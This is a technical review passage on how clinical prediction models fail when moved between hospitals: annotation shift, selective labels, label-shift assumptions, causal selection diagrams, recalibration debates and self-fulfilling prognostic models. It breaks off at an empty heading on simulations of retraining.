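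Agreement among radiologists does not rule out annotation shift. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) finds that the recorded rate of enlarged hearts in CheXpert is 18.3% for Black patients and 11.5% for White patients, while radiologists disagree about equally often across most groups. The paper infers that label noise is probably not a major cause of the model's uneven performance. This inference is reasonable for random errors. But radiologists who all overlook the same sign in the same patients will agree with one another, so low disagreement is weak evidence against systematic underdiagnosis.

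Annotation shift does more damage when the model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker deliberately mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative and trained models on the result. Where the groups were hard to distinguish in the images (an AUROC below 0.9 for predicting the group), performance did not fall significantly, because the model learned the correct pattern from the other group's labels. Where the groups were easier to distinguish, the model did worse on the mislabelled group. By the same logic, pooling source and target data so that the source's good labels outweigh the target's bad ones would help less the more easily the model can recognise which hospital an image comes from.

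### When doctors decide who gets a label

In World 1, the hospital misses cases at random. In practice, doctors choose whom to test, and only those patients get a reliable label. Such selective labels can hide cases and, worse, make a model rank patients in the wrong order.

Suppose a heart disease has two forms. One doesn't show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and affects 10% of patients whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. The other is visible on an ECG and affects 2% of patients with a normal ECG and 20% of those with an abnormal one. Doctors test for the disease in 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the invisible form, because their pain or blood results are worrying, and 5% of the rest.

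| | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 67% | 3% |
| Abnormal ECG | 30% | 30% |

A model that uses only ECGs and is trained only on tested patients will learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. This is correct for those patients, but among untested patients, the ones who might still benefit from an alert, a normal ECG means lower risk.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, worked out this mechanism and looked for it in real data. In their simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some disease could not be detected from the model's inputs. When testing was fully selective, the ranking became worse than chance once these undetectable cases made up roughly 35 to 40% of all cases.

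For the real test, the researchers used emergency-department records from an American academic hospital. They fine-tuned three large ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries from inside. The models predicted which of these patients would have a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had undergone neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Since these patients had no definitive diagnosis, the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the following 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

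That comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, so the drop could partly reflect the switch from procedures to cardiac events. To avoid this problem, Schubert and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained separate models on patients in Chongqing, China, whose arteries had all been examined. They then used each model to score the same untested American patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

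Selection may not fully explain the angina model's results. Heart-attack patients in the Chongqing data generally counted as negative examples of unstable angina, so the model may have learned that an alarming ECG points to a different diagnosis. That would not explain why the three American models failed, though.

Statisticians often try to correct for selective labels by giving more weight to tested patients of a kind that doctors rarely test. In the simulations, this failed when the weights depended only on the ECG but worked when they also used the clinical information behind the doctors' decisions. The model did not have that information.

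In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend the idea to a move between hospitals. They estimate a model's average error at a target hospital that has no labels, using a source hospital that has labels only for the patients it tested. They weight each labelled patient by how many times as common that kind of patient is at the target as at the source, divided by the chance that the source would have tested them. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the target and the source tests a quarter of them, each labelled patient of that kind counts eight times. Their full estimator adds a correction that makes it less sensitive to mistakes in these weights.

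The calculation identifies the target error under four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same features, the decision to test has nothing to do with the outcome.
- Patients with the same features run the same risk at both hospitals (covariate shift).
- The source tests at least some patients of every kind.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the target than at the source.

No data of this kind can directly verify the first two. Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the right answer. It was the least biased of the four methods they compared at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the source's. When they used real laboratory tests, the method estimated the model's error in predicting BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to be well above the unadjusted estimate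 at two hospitals. Nobody can check those higher estimates, because the untested patients have no results. In further simulations, a hidden factor that influenced both testing and outcome biased every method, as did a difference between hospitals in the risk for patients with the same features. The symptoms in Schubert and colleagues' example are such a hidden factor, and label shift changes the risk for patients with the same features.

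### What weaker assumptions make identifiable

Label shift is a strict assumption, and researchers have tried to relax it while still estimating the base rate from unlabelled patients.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed sparse joint shift. It lets the base rate change together with a few features, such as age and district, in any combination. The remaining features must keep the same distribution among people who share those few features and the same condition:

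p(remaining features | shifted features, y) = q(remaining features | shifted features, y)

The analyst needs to know in advance only that few features shifted, not which ones. Chen and colleagues prove that the target's features then determine everything else about it, including the base rate, as long as the unshifted features distinguish ill from healthy people well enough. The limit on shifted features is necessary because, if more than half could shift, every feature might count as shifted under at least one of two rival explanations, leaving none to decide between them.

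Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, focus on what they call conditional probability shift, the part of this that matters most for prediction. The analyst names the features, such as age, that the change in risk may depend on. In their example, 20% of younger people and 40% of older people at the source site have a disease. At the target site, the figures are 10% and 50%, perhaps because prevention for the elderly is poor there. If both age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% at both sites, so a method that adjusts only for a change in the overall rate would make no correction.

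Under their assumption, the prior-odds formula applies within each age group. A predicted risk of 30% falls to 16% for a young patient and rises to 39% for an old one. The method estimates each group's new rate with a version of expectation-maximisation, so it needs no local diagnoses. If a hospital is suspected of underdiagnosing older people, comparing the estimated rate of 50% for that group with the recorded rate would show where to look for missed cases.

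Other relaxations of label shift that look just as modest, such as factorizable joint shift, make the base rate impossible to identify from unlabelled data. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) describes factorizable joint shift as letting the likelihood ratio between ill and healthy people change between sites only by a constant factor. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) explains that, for a single disease, every possible base rate then fits the target's unlabelled data. This is because a constant factor in the likelihood ratio has the same effect on a patient's odds as a new base rate. Recalibrating the intercept makes this kind of correction, so someone who cannot assume full label shift needs local labels to know how far to move it. By contrast, the same paper expects sparse joint shift to be identifiable most of the time.

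None of these assumptions can distinguish World 1 from World 2 by itself. If the hospital records the harmless lookalike condition, and some patients at the source site had it, sparse joint shift can account for the condition being more common at the hospital and attribute the extra alerts to it. If nobody records the condition, the method will fit the World 1 explanation and give 30% in both worlds.

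### A category the target never records

Annotation standards can differ so much that one site has no label for something another site diagnoses. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data labelled with six breast tumour subtypes. They then tested it on 987 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where the labels follow a standard with only five. The missing subtype, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training data.

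The researchers used expectation-maximisation to estimate the share of each subtype at the target from unlabelled predictions. The method put claudin-low at 7.5%, although no patient there could have that label. In a second cohort of 266 patients, it gave 7.2%. From the predictions alone, a subtype that the target's standard excludes looked like a rare one. Two procedures designed to detect absent categories also did not do so reliably. One of them sometimes flagged categories as absent when none were, and in the worst case these errors lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points.

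Specifying that claudin-low was not an allowed label raised the model's accuracy on the 987 patients from 73.8% to 79.7%. Expectation-maximisation without that information reached 76.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers must take the list of allowed labels from a cohort's documentation, because these methods cannot recover it from predictions.

They describe the gain as a change in the rules of evaluation, not an improvement in the model. It is also a gain in agreement with the records. Some of the 987 tumours may well be claudin-low by the source's criteria, in which case the estimate of 7.5% could be closer to the biology than the recorded zero. Where both standards are legitimate, it makes sense to follow the local one. But the same step would also raise measured accuracy at a hospital that never records a disease because it never tests for it.

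### Testing which parts of the data have shifted

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to diagnose shifts systematically in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In their skin-disease example, age and sex influence both the disease and the image, and the disease influences the image. For each variable, the method tests whether its distribution still differs between the sites after they are matched on that variable's causes. To test the image, for instance, it reweights the cases so that both sites have the same mix of ages, sexes and diseases, then checks whether the images still differ between the sites.

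The researchers first checked the method on data where they knew the answer. When they compared random halves of the same data, the tests gave false alarms at about the intended 5% rate. The tests also detected shifts that they had planted.

They then applied it to a model that recognises skin conditions, trained on about 12,000 American cases and tested on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from about 1 percentage point in the American data to almost 13 in the Colombian data. The tests showed that everything had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, three skin conditions differed in frequency even after accounting for age and sex, and the images differed too. The data therefore did not fit any assumption of a single shift, and none of the conditions that would guarantee that fairness transfers held.

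Their other application was a model that predicts stays of more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units of the same hospital system. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The model had done comparatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units, but it did comparatively well for that age group in the cardiac units.

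The tests need a roughly correct causal graph and a labelled sample from the target site. The labels are the weak point because, in Schrouff and colleagues' scheme, a direct effect of the site on the label can mean either that the disease is more or less common there or that the site assigns labels differently. Compared with the source hospital, where 10% of patients are ill, World 1 and World 2 would both show a higher recorded rate of illness and more alerts among patients recorded as healthy. The tests would therefore give the same result in both, and only re-examining patients would tell them apart.

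## Causal criteria for deciding what to adapt to

Once they had data from the target site, Schrouff and colleagues used a causal graph to find out what had changed. Developers can also draw such a graph before a move, without any data from the target. They mark the parts they expect to differ, such as doctors' prescribing habits, and build a model that does not depend on those parts.

### Marking what varies between sites

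A selection diagram is a causal graph with added square nodes. An arrow from a square to a variable means that sites may differ in how that variable comes about. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from two recorded features, chest pain and aspirin use:

- smoking → lung cancer → chest pain
- smoking → aspirin → chest pain
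- ■ → aspirin

Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and doctors give smokers aspirin because smokers are also prone to heart disease. The data do not include smoking status. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are stable, meaning they are the same at every hospital. Prescribing depends on local policy, so the square in the causal diagram, which marks a mechanism that can vary between sites, points to aspirin.

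A prediction is stable if it is statistically independent of every square. With enough data, developers at any of the hospitals would then estimate the same risk for the same patient.

A model that uses both features is not stable, because two paths link aspirin to cancer and an ordinary model mixes them. One path runs through chest pain, since pain that persists despite a painkiller is more worrying. The other runs back through smoking, since a patient on aspirin is more likely to smoke, and this path is unstable because it includes the prescribing policy.

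### One patient at three hospitals

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so the overall rate is 10%. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with lung cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. The three hospitals below differ only in who gets aspirin. The table shows the risk of lung cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain.

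| | Source: 80% of smokers, 20% of others | Target 1: 50% of everyone | Target 2: 20% of smokers, 80% of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| Source model with both features | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Unstable variables dropped | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Graph surgery | 47% | 47% | 47% |

In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) describe a procedure for dropping variables. The analyst starts with every recorded feature, removes any that has an unstable path to the disease, and repeats the check on the rest. In this example, the analyst removes aspirin and then chest pain, because how often pain occurs depends on who is taking aspirin. With no features left, every patient's predicted risk is the base rate of 10%.

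Graph surgery, the method of the 2019 paper, keeps more. It predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use directly, instead of a doctor choosing it with smoking in mind. In the diagram, this cuts all the arrows into aspirin, including the one from the square. What remains is

risk of cancer ∝ P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

For this patient, multiplying the base-rate odds of 0.10/0.90 by 0.40/0.05 gives odds of 0.89, or a risk of 47%. The calculation uses the fact that aspirin relieves pain but leaves out the hint that the patient smokes.

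Another option is to estimate what a symptom would have been without treatment. In Subbaswamy and Saria's example, meningitis lowers a patient's blood pressure, but so do beta-blockers, which the patient may be taking. If the drug lowers the pressure by 15 points and the reading is 85, the model uses 100. This removes only the drug's influence, but the analyst has to know the size of the drug's effect and assume that it simply adds to the disease's effect.

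Stable predictions can still be wrong. Graph surgery's predictions are 11 points too low at the source and 17 points too high at Target 2, where the ordinary model's are off by 28 points. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the diagram is right, no other prediction that carries over without adjustment does better. An ordinary model can still do better if the sites are similar.

Two of the group's papers measured this trade-off on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, treating seasons as sites. In one, graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. The other, *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), compared a model using all the weather data with one using only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical search had picked out as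 stable. In new seasons, the stable model had a higher average squared error (58 against 51), but its errors spanned a smaller range (35 against 105). A hospital that chooses a stable model therefore accepts a higher average error to reduce the risk of an unexpectedly large one.

### When the outcome's own mechanism varies

Now suppose a square points to lung cancer, perhaps because some regions have more asbestos. Then no choice of features gives a stable risk. Graph surgery can still cut the arrows into cancer and keep P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin), which gives 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. But that figure assumes half of all patients have cancer. It measures how well the symptoms fit the disease, and the analyst must supply the local base rate to turn it into a risk. A base rate of 10% gives 47% again, and 20% gives 67%. The model can therefore keep what it learned elsewhere about symptoms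 and take only the base rate from the target, for example by testing a random sample of patients.

This fallback is not available for prognosis. A model that predicts death after surgery from age and blood tests uses features that come before the outcome, so developers have no later symptoms from which to infer the outcome. If care after surgery differs between hospitals, they need either outcomes from the target hospital or specific knowledge of how its care differs.

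### The case against reflexive recalibration

Most hospitals compare predictions with outcomes and refit the intercept if the two disagree, without drawing a causal diagram. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines reflexive recalibration as any mathematical adjustment that analysts make in response to miscalibration without considering its cause. The paper traces the habit partly to methodological advice, including Van Calster and colleagues' recommendation to consider an update whenever calibration is poor.

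Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of the Framingham model of heart disease risk, which was developed in a mostly white population. It overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In each case, researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rate with the new group's, without discussing why the predictions had been wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for an ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which doctors now generally reject unless there is a strong causal reason for it.

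Their main argument is a thought experiment. Hospital A develops Model X to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it, creating Model X\*. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Which model is better depends on facts that the calibration data do not contain:

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
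| A's pathology is typical and B's is unusual | X in most places |
| B's pathology is typical and A's is unusual | X\* in most places |
| Both approaches are common | X or X\*, depending on the hospital's pathology |
| Three approaches are common | X, X\* or a third model, depending on the hospital's pathology |
| B is about to adopt A's approach | X, even at B |

Swaminathan and colleagues expect using X\* to cause outright harm if B is unusual or about to switch. If B is unusual, the harm presumably falls on other hospitals that adopt X\*, since B's own patients get figures that suit B's grading as long as B keeps it. If B is about to switch, the new model will already be out of date when it reaches B, the hospital that supplied the data.

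They also collected cases in which investigators had looked for a cause:

| Prediction | Error in the new setting | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium in intensive care | Too high | Different admission policies and sedation |
| Heart and metabolic disease within seven years | Too high | More people taking statins and blood-pressure drugs, and a different definition of cardiovascular disease |
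| Prostate cancer found by biopsy | Too low | Doctors taking 12 tissue samples instead of six, and changes in how pathologists grade tumours |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | Too low | A model from community patients applied to high-risk stroke patients |
| Death within 30 days of a heart attack | Too low | A model from a clinical trial, whose participants were younger and had fewer other illnesses |

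Another problem with the prostate model was that the trial behind it asked every participant about family history, whereas clinics tend to record only striking cases, such as a relative who died young. A recorded family history therefore signals more risk in a clinic than in the trial, and changing the intercept can't correct that. Refitting the intercept also failed for two dementia models, which were built on data from younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol relate differently to the disease.

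Swaminathan and colleagues argue that a practice or a type of patient matters in all these cases, not the place. A hospital that knows how many samples its doctors take can choose the right prostate model without collecting its own outcomes. The evidence for the causes is weaker than the table may suggest, because most are explanations that researchers offered after seeing the error, and several are hedged with "may". Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding causes takes expertise and good data, and they do not object to recalibrating once someone has investigated the cause.

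### The case for checking every site repeatedly

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite worry, that hospitals rely on test results from other sites. Developers usually test a model on one or a few outside datasets, often chosen for availability, and then sell it widely. After outside researchers criticised one widely sold sepsis model, its developer announced it would tune the model to each hospital.

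Youssef and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records before using it. The hospital then runs the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares them with what happened. Developers fine-tune the model on those data, and the hospital repeats the check for as long as the model is in use.

Their strongest argument is that nobody can tell from a distance whether a model will transfer. The longer version of the article, *All models are local* (2023), points out that there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still differ in workflow and equipment. A list of known causes helps little if the hospital has a cause that isn't on it. Local checks can also cover what staff do with an alert, which a causal account of the disease leaves out. The same prediction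 may lead to treatment at one hospital and no response at another.

This position has its own causal criterion. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and a co-author of Youssef and colleagues' article, says that models based purely on biology should work everywhere, but models that depend on how hospitals operate, such as those that predict readmission, don't need to. Shah would suspect a problem with a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

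The line is hard to draw. Shah's example of a biological model is the pooled cohort equation for heart attacks and strokes, which is also one of Swaminathan and colleagues' cases. It overestimated risk in a more recent group of patients, possibly because people now eat less salt and trans fat. Hospital operations, which Shah would let a model learn locally, include decisions about whom to test and admit, and many local harms arise from those decisions. Shah insists that every model work for every racial and ethnic group, but a hospital that checks this against its own records may miss a failure. Silent mode compares predictions with what Youssef and colleagues call clinical ground truth, but Cabitza (2026) describes the assumption that correct, objective labels exist as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in clinical machine learning.

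Swaminathan and colleagues object that validating a sepsis model separately at every American hospital with an intensive care unit would cost too much and take too long. There are about 5,000 such hospitals, and many of their units have fewer than five beds. Software could automate much of the work, but small units would still have too few patients for precise estimates. A four-bed unit whose patients stay four days on average treats at most 365 people a year. If a tenth of them develop sepsis, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way after a full year. A check every three months would include only about nine sepsis cases.

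Youssef and colleagues wrote before this objection appeared, but they argue that even small amounts of local data can help. They cite a model of patient deterioration that developers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic. That is a fair answer for a disease that changes predictions drastically, but it does not show that a tiny unit could notice a moderate error or an update that had made the model worse for a small group. Small units could pool their data, but first deciding which units are alike in the ways that matter requires the kind of causal knowledge that Swaminathan and colleagues want.

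The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shah also co-authored *Against reflexive recalibration*, and a hospital can check a model regularly and still investigate before changing it. The camps disagree mainly about what should happen automatically when a check fails, since Youssef and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the normal next step.

### Choosing between adaptive and invariant models

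*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design procedure for making this choice. Developers first state the prediction, its inputs and the places where hospitals will use it. They then draw a causal graph, mark what may vary, check which solutions are feasible, and choose one. An adaptive solution uses data from the new site to change the model after deployment, while a non-adaptive one stays fixed. Adaptation takes time and computing power, and privacy law may prohibit it, but a fixed model can't use information specific to the site.

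In one of Butler and colleagues' cases, a model uses a blood marker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, to predict severe dementia within two years. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means that severe dementia is close. A model trained at such a clinic would raise false alarms at one that prescribes early. By default, Butler and colleagues leave the prescription out and use the marker. If data from the new clinic are available beforehand, developers can keep the prescription and reweight for the new clinic's prescribing policy. They can also keep it without reweighting if the loss of accuracy is small, though Butler and colleagues concede that this is hard to know in advance.

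*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a hospital with a few labelled patients benefits from leaving features out. It notes that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary models trained on source data frequently beat causal ones. Developers often cannot identify the stable features, and the ones they do identify may predict poorly.

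Their simplest example has an outcome with two causes and two symptoms. Between the sites, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of each variable's own random variation. The expected squared errors at the target are:

| Source model | Error at the target |
|---|---|
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| Both causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 |
| Both causes only | 1 |

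The full model is better for shifts below about 1.2, and the model without the shifted symptom is better for larger ones. A model that uses only the causes has twice the error of the best stable model because it leaves out a symptom that is still predictive.

If the hospital does not know t, it can use labelled patients to choose between the candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the difference between the candidates' errors, and that no method can reliably use fewer. The difference is 0.83 at t = 3 and 0.06 at t = 1, so choosing correctly takes about 15 times as many patients at the smaller shift, where a wrong choice also adds less error. Their procedure first rejects source models that differ too much from one trained only on the target's labels, then narrows down the rest. If it rejects them all, it uses the target-only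 model. In simulations at medium shifts, the procedure did worse than the stable model with four labelled cases and came much closer to it with eight.

These results cover linear models and assume the target's labels are correct. The procedure could therefore favour a model that reproduces a hospital's consistent omissions, as could the formal test described earlier for choosing an update.

### Stable practices can be unjust, and varying ones can be right

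Whether a mechanism varies and whether a model should follow it are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs:

| | A model should reproduce it | A model should not reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between sites | Better treatment lowers deaths at one hospital | One hospital seldom tests patients who need an interpreter |
| The same at every site | Lung cancer causes chest pain | Every hospital seldom tests patients who need an interpreter |

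A selection diagram uses squares to mark only what differs between hospitals. Suppose every source hospital tests patients who need an interpreter half as often as others and therefore records half as many of their cases. No square points to testing, because testing does not vary, so graph surgery leaves the pattern in place. A statistical search for relationships that hold at every source hospital would select the link between needing an interpreter and having fewer recorded cases as reliable. If the model moves to a hospital with interpreters on every ward, the local records will show more cases among these patients than the model predicts, and learning from those records would remove a harm that the source hospitals share. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) makes a related argument for adaptation, since models are less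 accurate for women and minorities, whom older clinical data underrepresent.

Whether to adapt to a difference in treatment can also depend on what the model is for. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria recall a model of death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The hospital tended to send those patients straight to intensive care, which did lower their risk. A model that forecasts deaths at a hospital with the same policy should include that benefit. But the developers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, and for that purpose the low estimate was dangerous because it could have kept patients with asthma from getting the care they needed. If the data had recorded intensive care, the model could have estimated the risk with and without it.

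Butler and colleagues describe a hospital where asthma also appears to protect patients, in this case from readmission with heart failure. The pattern comes from the admission policy: patients with severe asthma could be admitted with mild heart failure, while those without asthma had to be sicker. Asthma neither helped these patients nor got them better care, so developers have no reason to carry the pattern over to a hospital that admits more freely. To remove it, they would weight each patient by the inverse of the chance of admission, which requires data on people the hospital turned away. The two hospitals' records look alike, so developers need to know how each hospital worked to distinguish a real benefit from an effect of the admission policy.

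Knowing exactly why a site's data differ may not settle whether to adapt to them. Suppose a hospital that takes six tissue samples per prostate biopsy imports a model from one that takes 12. Its records show less cancer than the model predicts, and an investigator finds that this is because six samples miss tumours that 12 would catch. Lowering the predictions would make them match the records but falsely reassure some men who have cancer. Leaving them unchanged would preserve an estimate of what a more thorough biopsy would find and give doctors a reason to take more samples. But more samples also turn up slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. To choose, the hospital has to weigh missed cancers against needless treatment.

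## Proofs and simulations of models that change the outcomes they predict

A deployed model can change the records that developers later use to update it. The model may then learn a local practice that it helped to create.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on this problem, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction.

### How AUROC can rise while patients do worse

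*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to keep the therapy only for patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating exactly the patients who benefited.

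Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, the figures are 70% and 30%. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, so 10 more patients in every 100 die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the patients who lost treatment already had the worse forecast and their extra deaths widen the survival gap between the groups.

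Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, it now treats only one of the two groups defined by that feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good forecast, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of how well it performed on historical data. A good result in an external validation therefore does not rule out the problem.

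In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and some raised AUROC by more than 0.1. The proofs do not yet cover continuous features or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, as most do. However, doctors do use the kind of policy that van Amsterdam and colleagues warn about. They use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Whether that harms anyone depends on how much those patients would have gained from treatment, which the score does not predict.

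### The same forecast can bring treatment or take it away

In this simple setting, we can tell whether a model did harm if we know whom the hospital treated before and after adopting it and whether AUROC rose or fell.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
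| Patients with a good forecast | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so any change in AUROC comes from that group. In the top row, high-risk patients gain a treatment. If the treatment works, their outcomes move closer to those of low-risk patients, the two groups become harder to tell apart, and AUROC falls. If a hospital withdrew the model because its AUROC fell, it would lose a model that saved lives.

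In the earlier hospital example, patients from one district arrive late in their illness. Suppose they make up half of all patients, 40% of them die compared with 20% of the others, and the model predicts both rates correctly. The model's AUROC is 0.62. If the hospital offers high-risk patients a new treatment that halves their death rate, AUROC drops to 0.50, no better than chance. Suppose instead that everyone used to get intensive care, but the hospital runs short of beds and reserves it for patients with low predicted risk. If the death rate among the late arrivals rises to 60%, AUROC increases to 0.71.

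The predicted 40% was equally accurate in both cases, but the hospital used it differently. If an analyst lowered these patients' scores on the grounds that their high risk reflects late referral, the patients would keep their access to intensive care but would not get the new treatment. Deciding whether to remove such a pattern from a model therefore requires knowing what the hospital will do with the score.

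Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look back on a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have detected a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and is still calibrated after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes. Such a model's predictions match outcomes under both the old treatment policy and the new one, so the outcomes must be the same under both, and the model has not improved anybody's treatment.

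A model that helps patients should therefore lose calibration. More deaths than predicted suggest harm and fewer suggest benefit, although a new drug or a change in the mix of patients could also produce either result.

The usual response to lost calibration is to refit the model, which removes the warning. After recalibration, the radiotherapy model predicts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital keeps withholding treatment from these patients, 30% of them survive, and at the next check the predictions match the outcomes perfectly. The theorem applies to the recalibrated model too. It is calibrated before and after its own introduction because it left the harmful policy unchanged. Good calibration after an update is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

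With more features, calibration can also hide a treatment change that saves some patients and kills others. It compares averages among patients with the same score, and such a change could leave those averages the same.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains the apparently conflicting result that, on average, decisions based on a calibrated model are no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. This result uses net benefit to measure harm, with a fixed credit for each treated patient who has the outcome and a fixed penalty for each treated patient who does not. That measure suits a disease for which all sick patients benefit equally from treatment, but not radiotherapy that works on only one of two kinds of tumour. The paper notes that even where net benefit is the right measure, a model that does no harm overall can harm subgroups.

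### Two feedback loops in intensive care

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe what happens when hospitals keep updating their prognostic models. Their first example is about extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO takes many staff and often causes complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient therefore does not get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients. When developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

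The 9% and 0% are illustrative, but they show how a narrow exclusion can come to seem certain. Improvements in ECMO might meanwhile have raised these patients' chances well above 10%, and the hospital would never find out because it no longer treats any of them.

Some of the excluded patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both hinder learning. In either case, the hospital's records show a patient with a poor forecast who died without ECMO.

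In the other loop, a prediction leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. An evaluator comparing predictions with outcomes sees a high predicted risk and no event, and concludes that the model overestimates risk. More effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may remove its useful signals.

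Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do, an apparent fall in accuracy may be a sign of success. This measure helps with the sepsis model, but in the ECMO case the harm continues because staff always follow the model.

### Simulations of retraining

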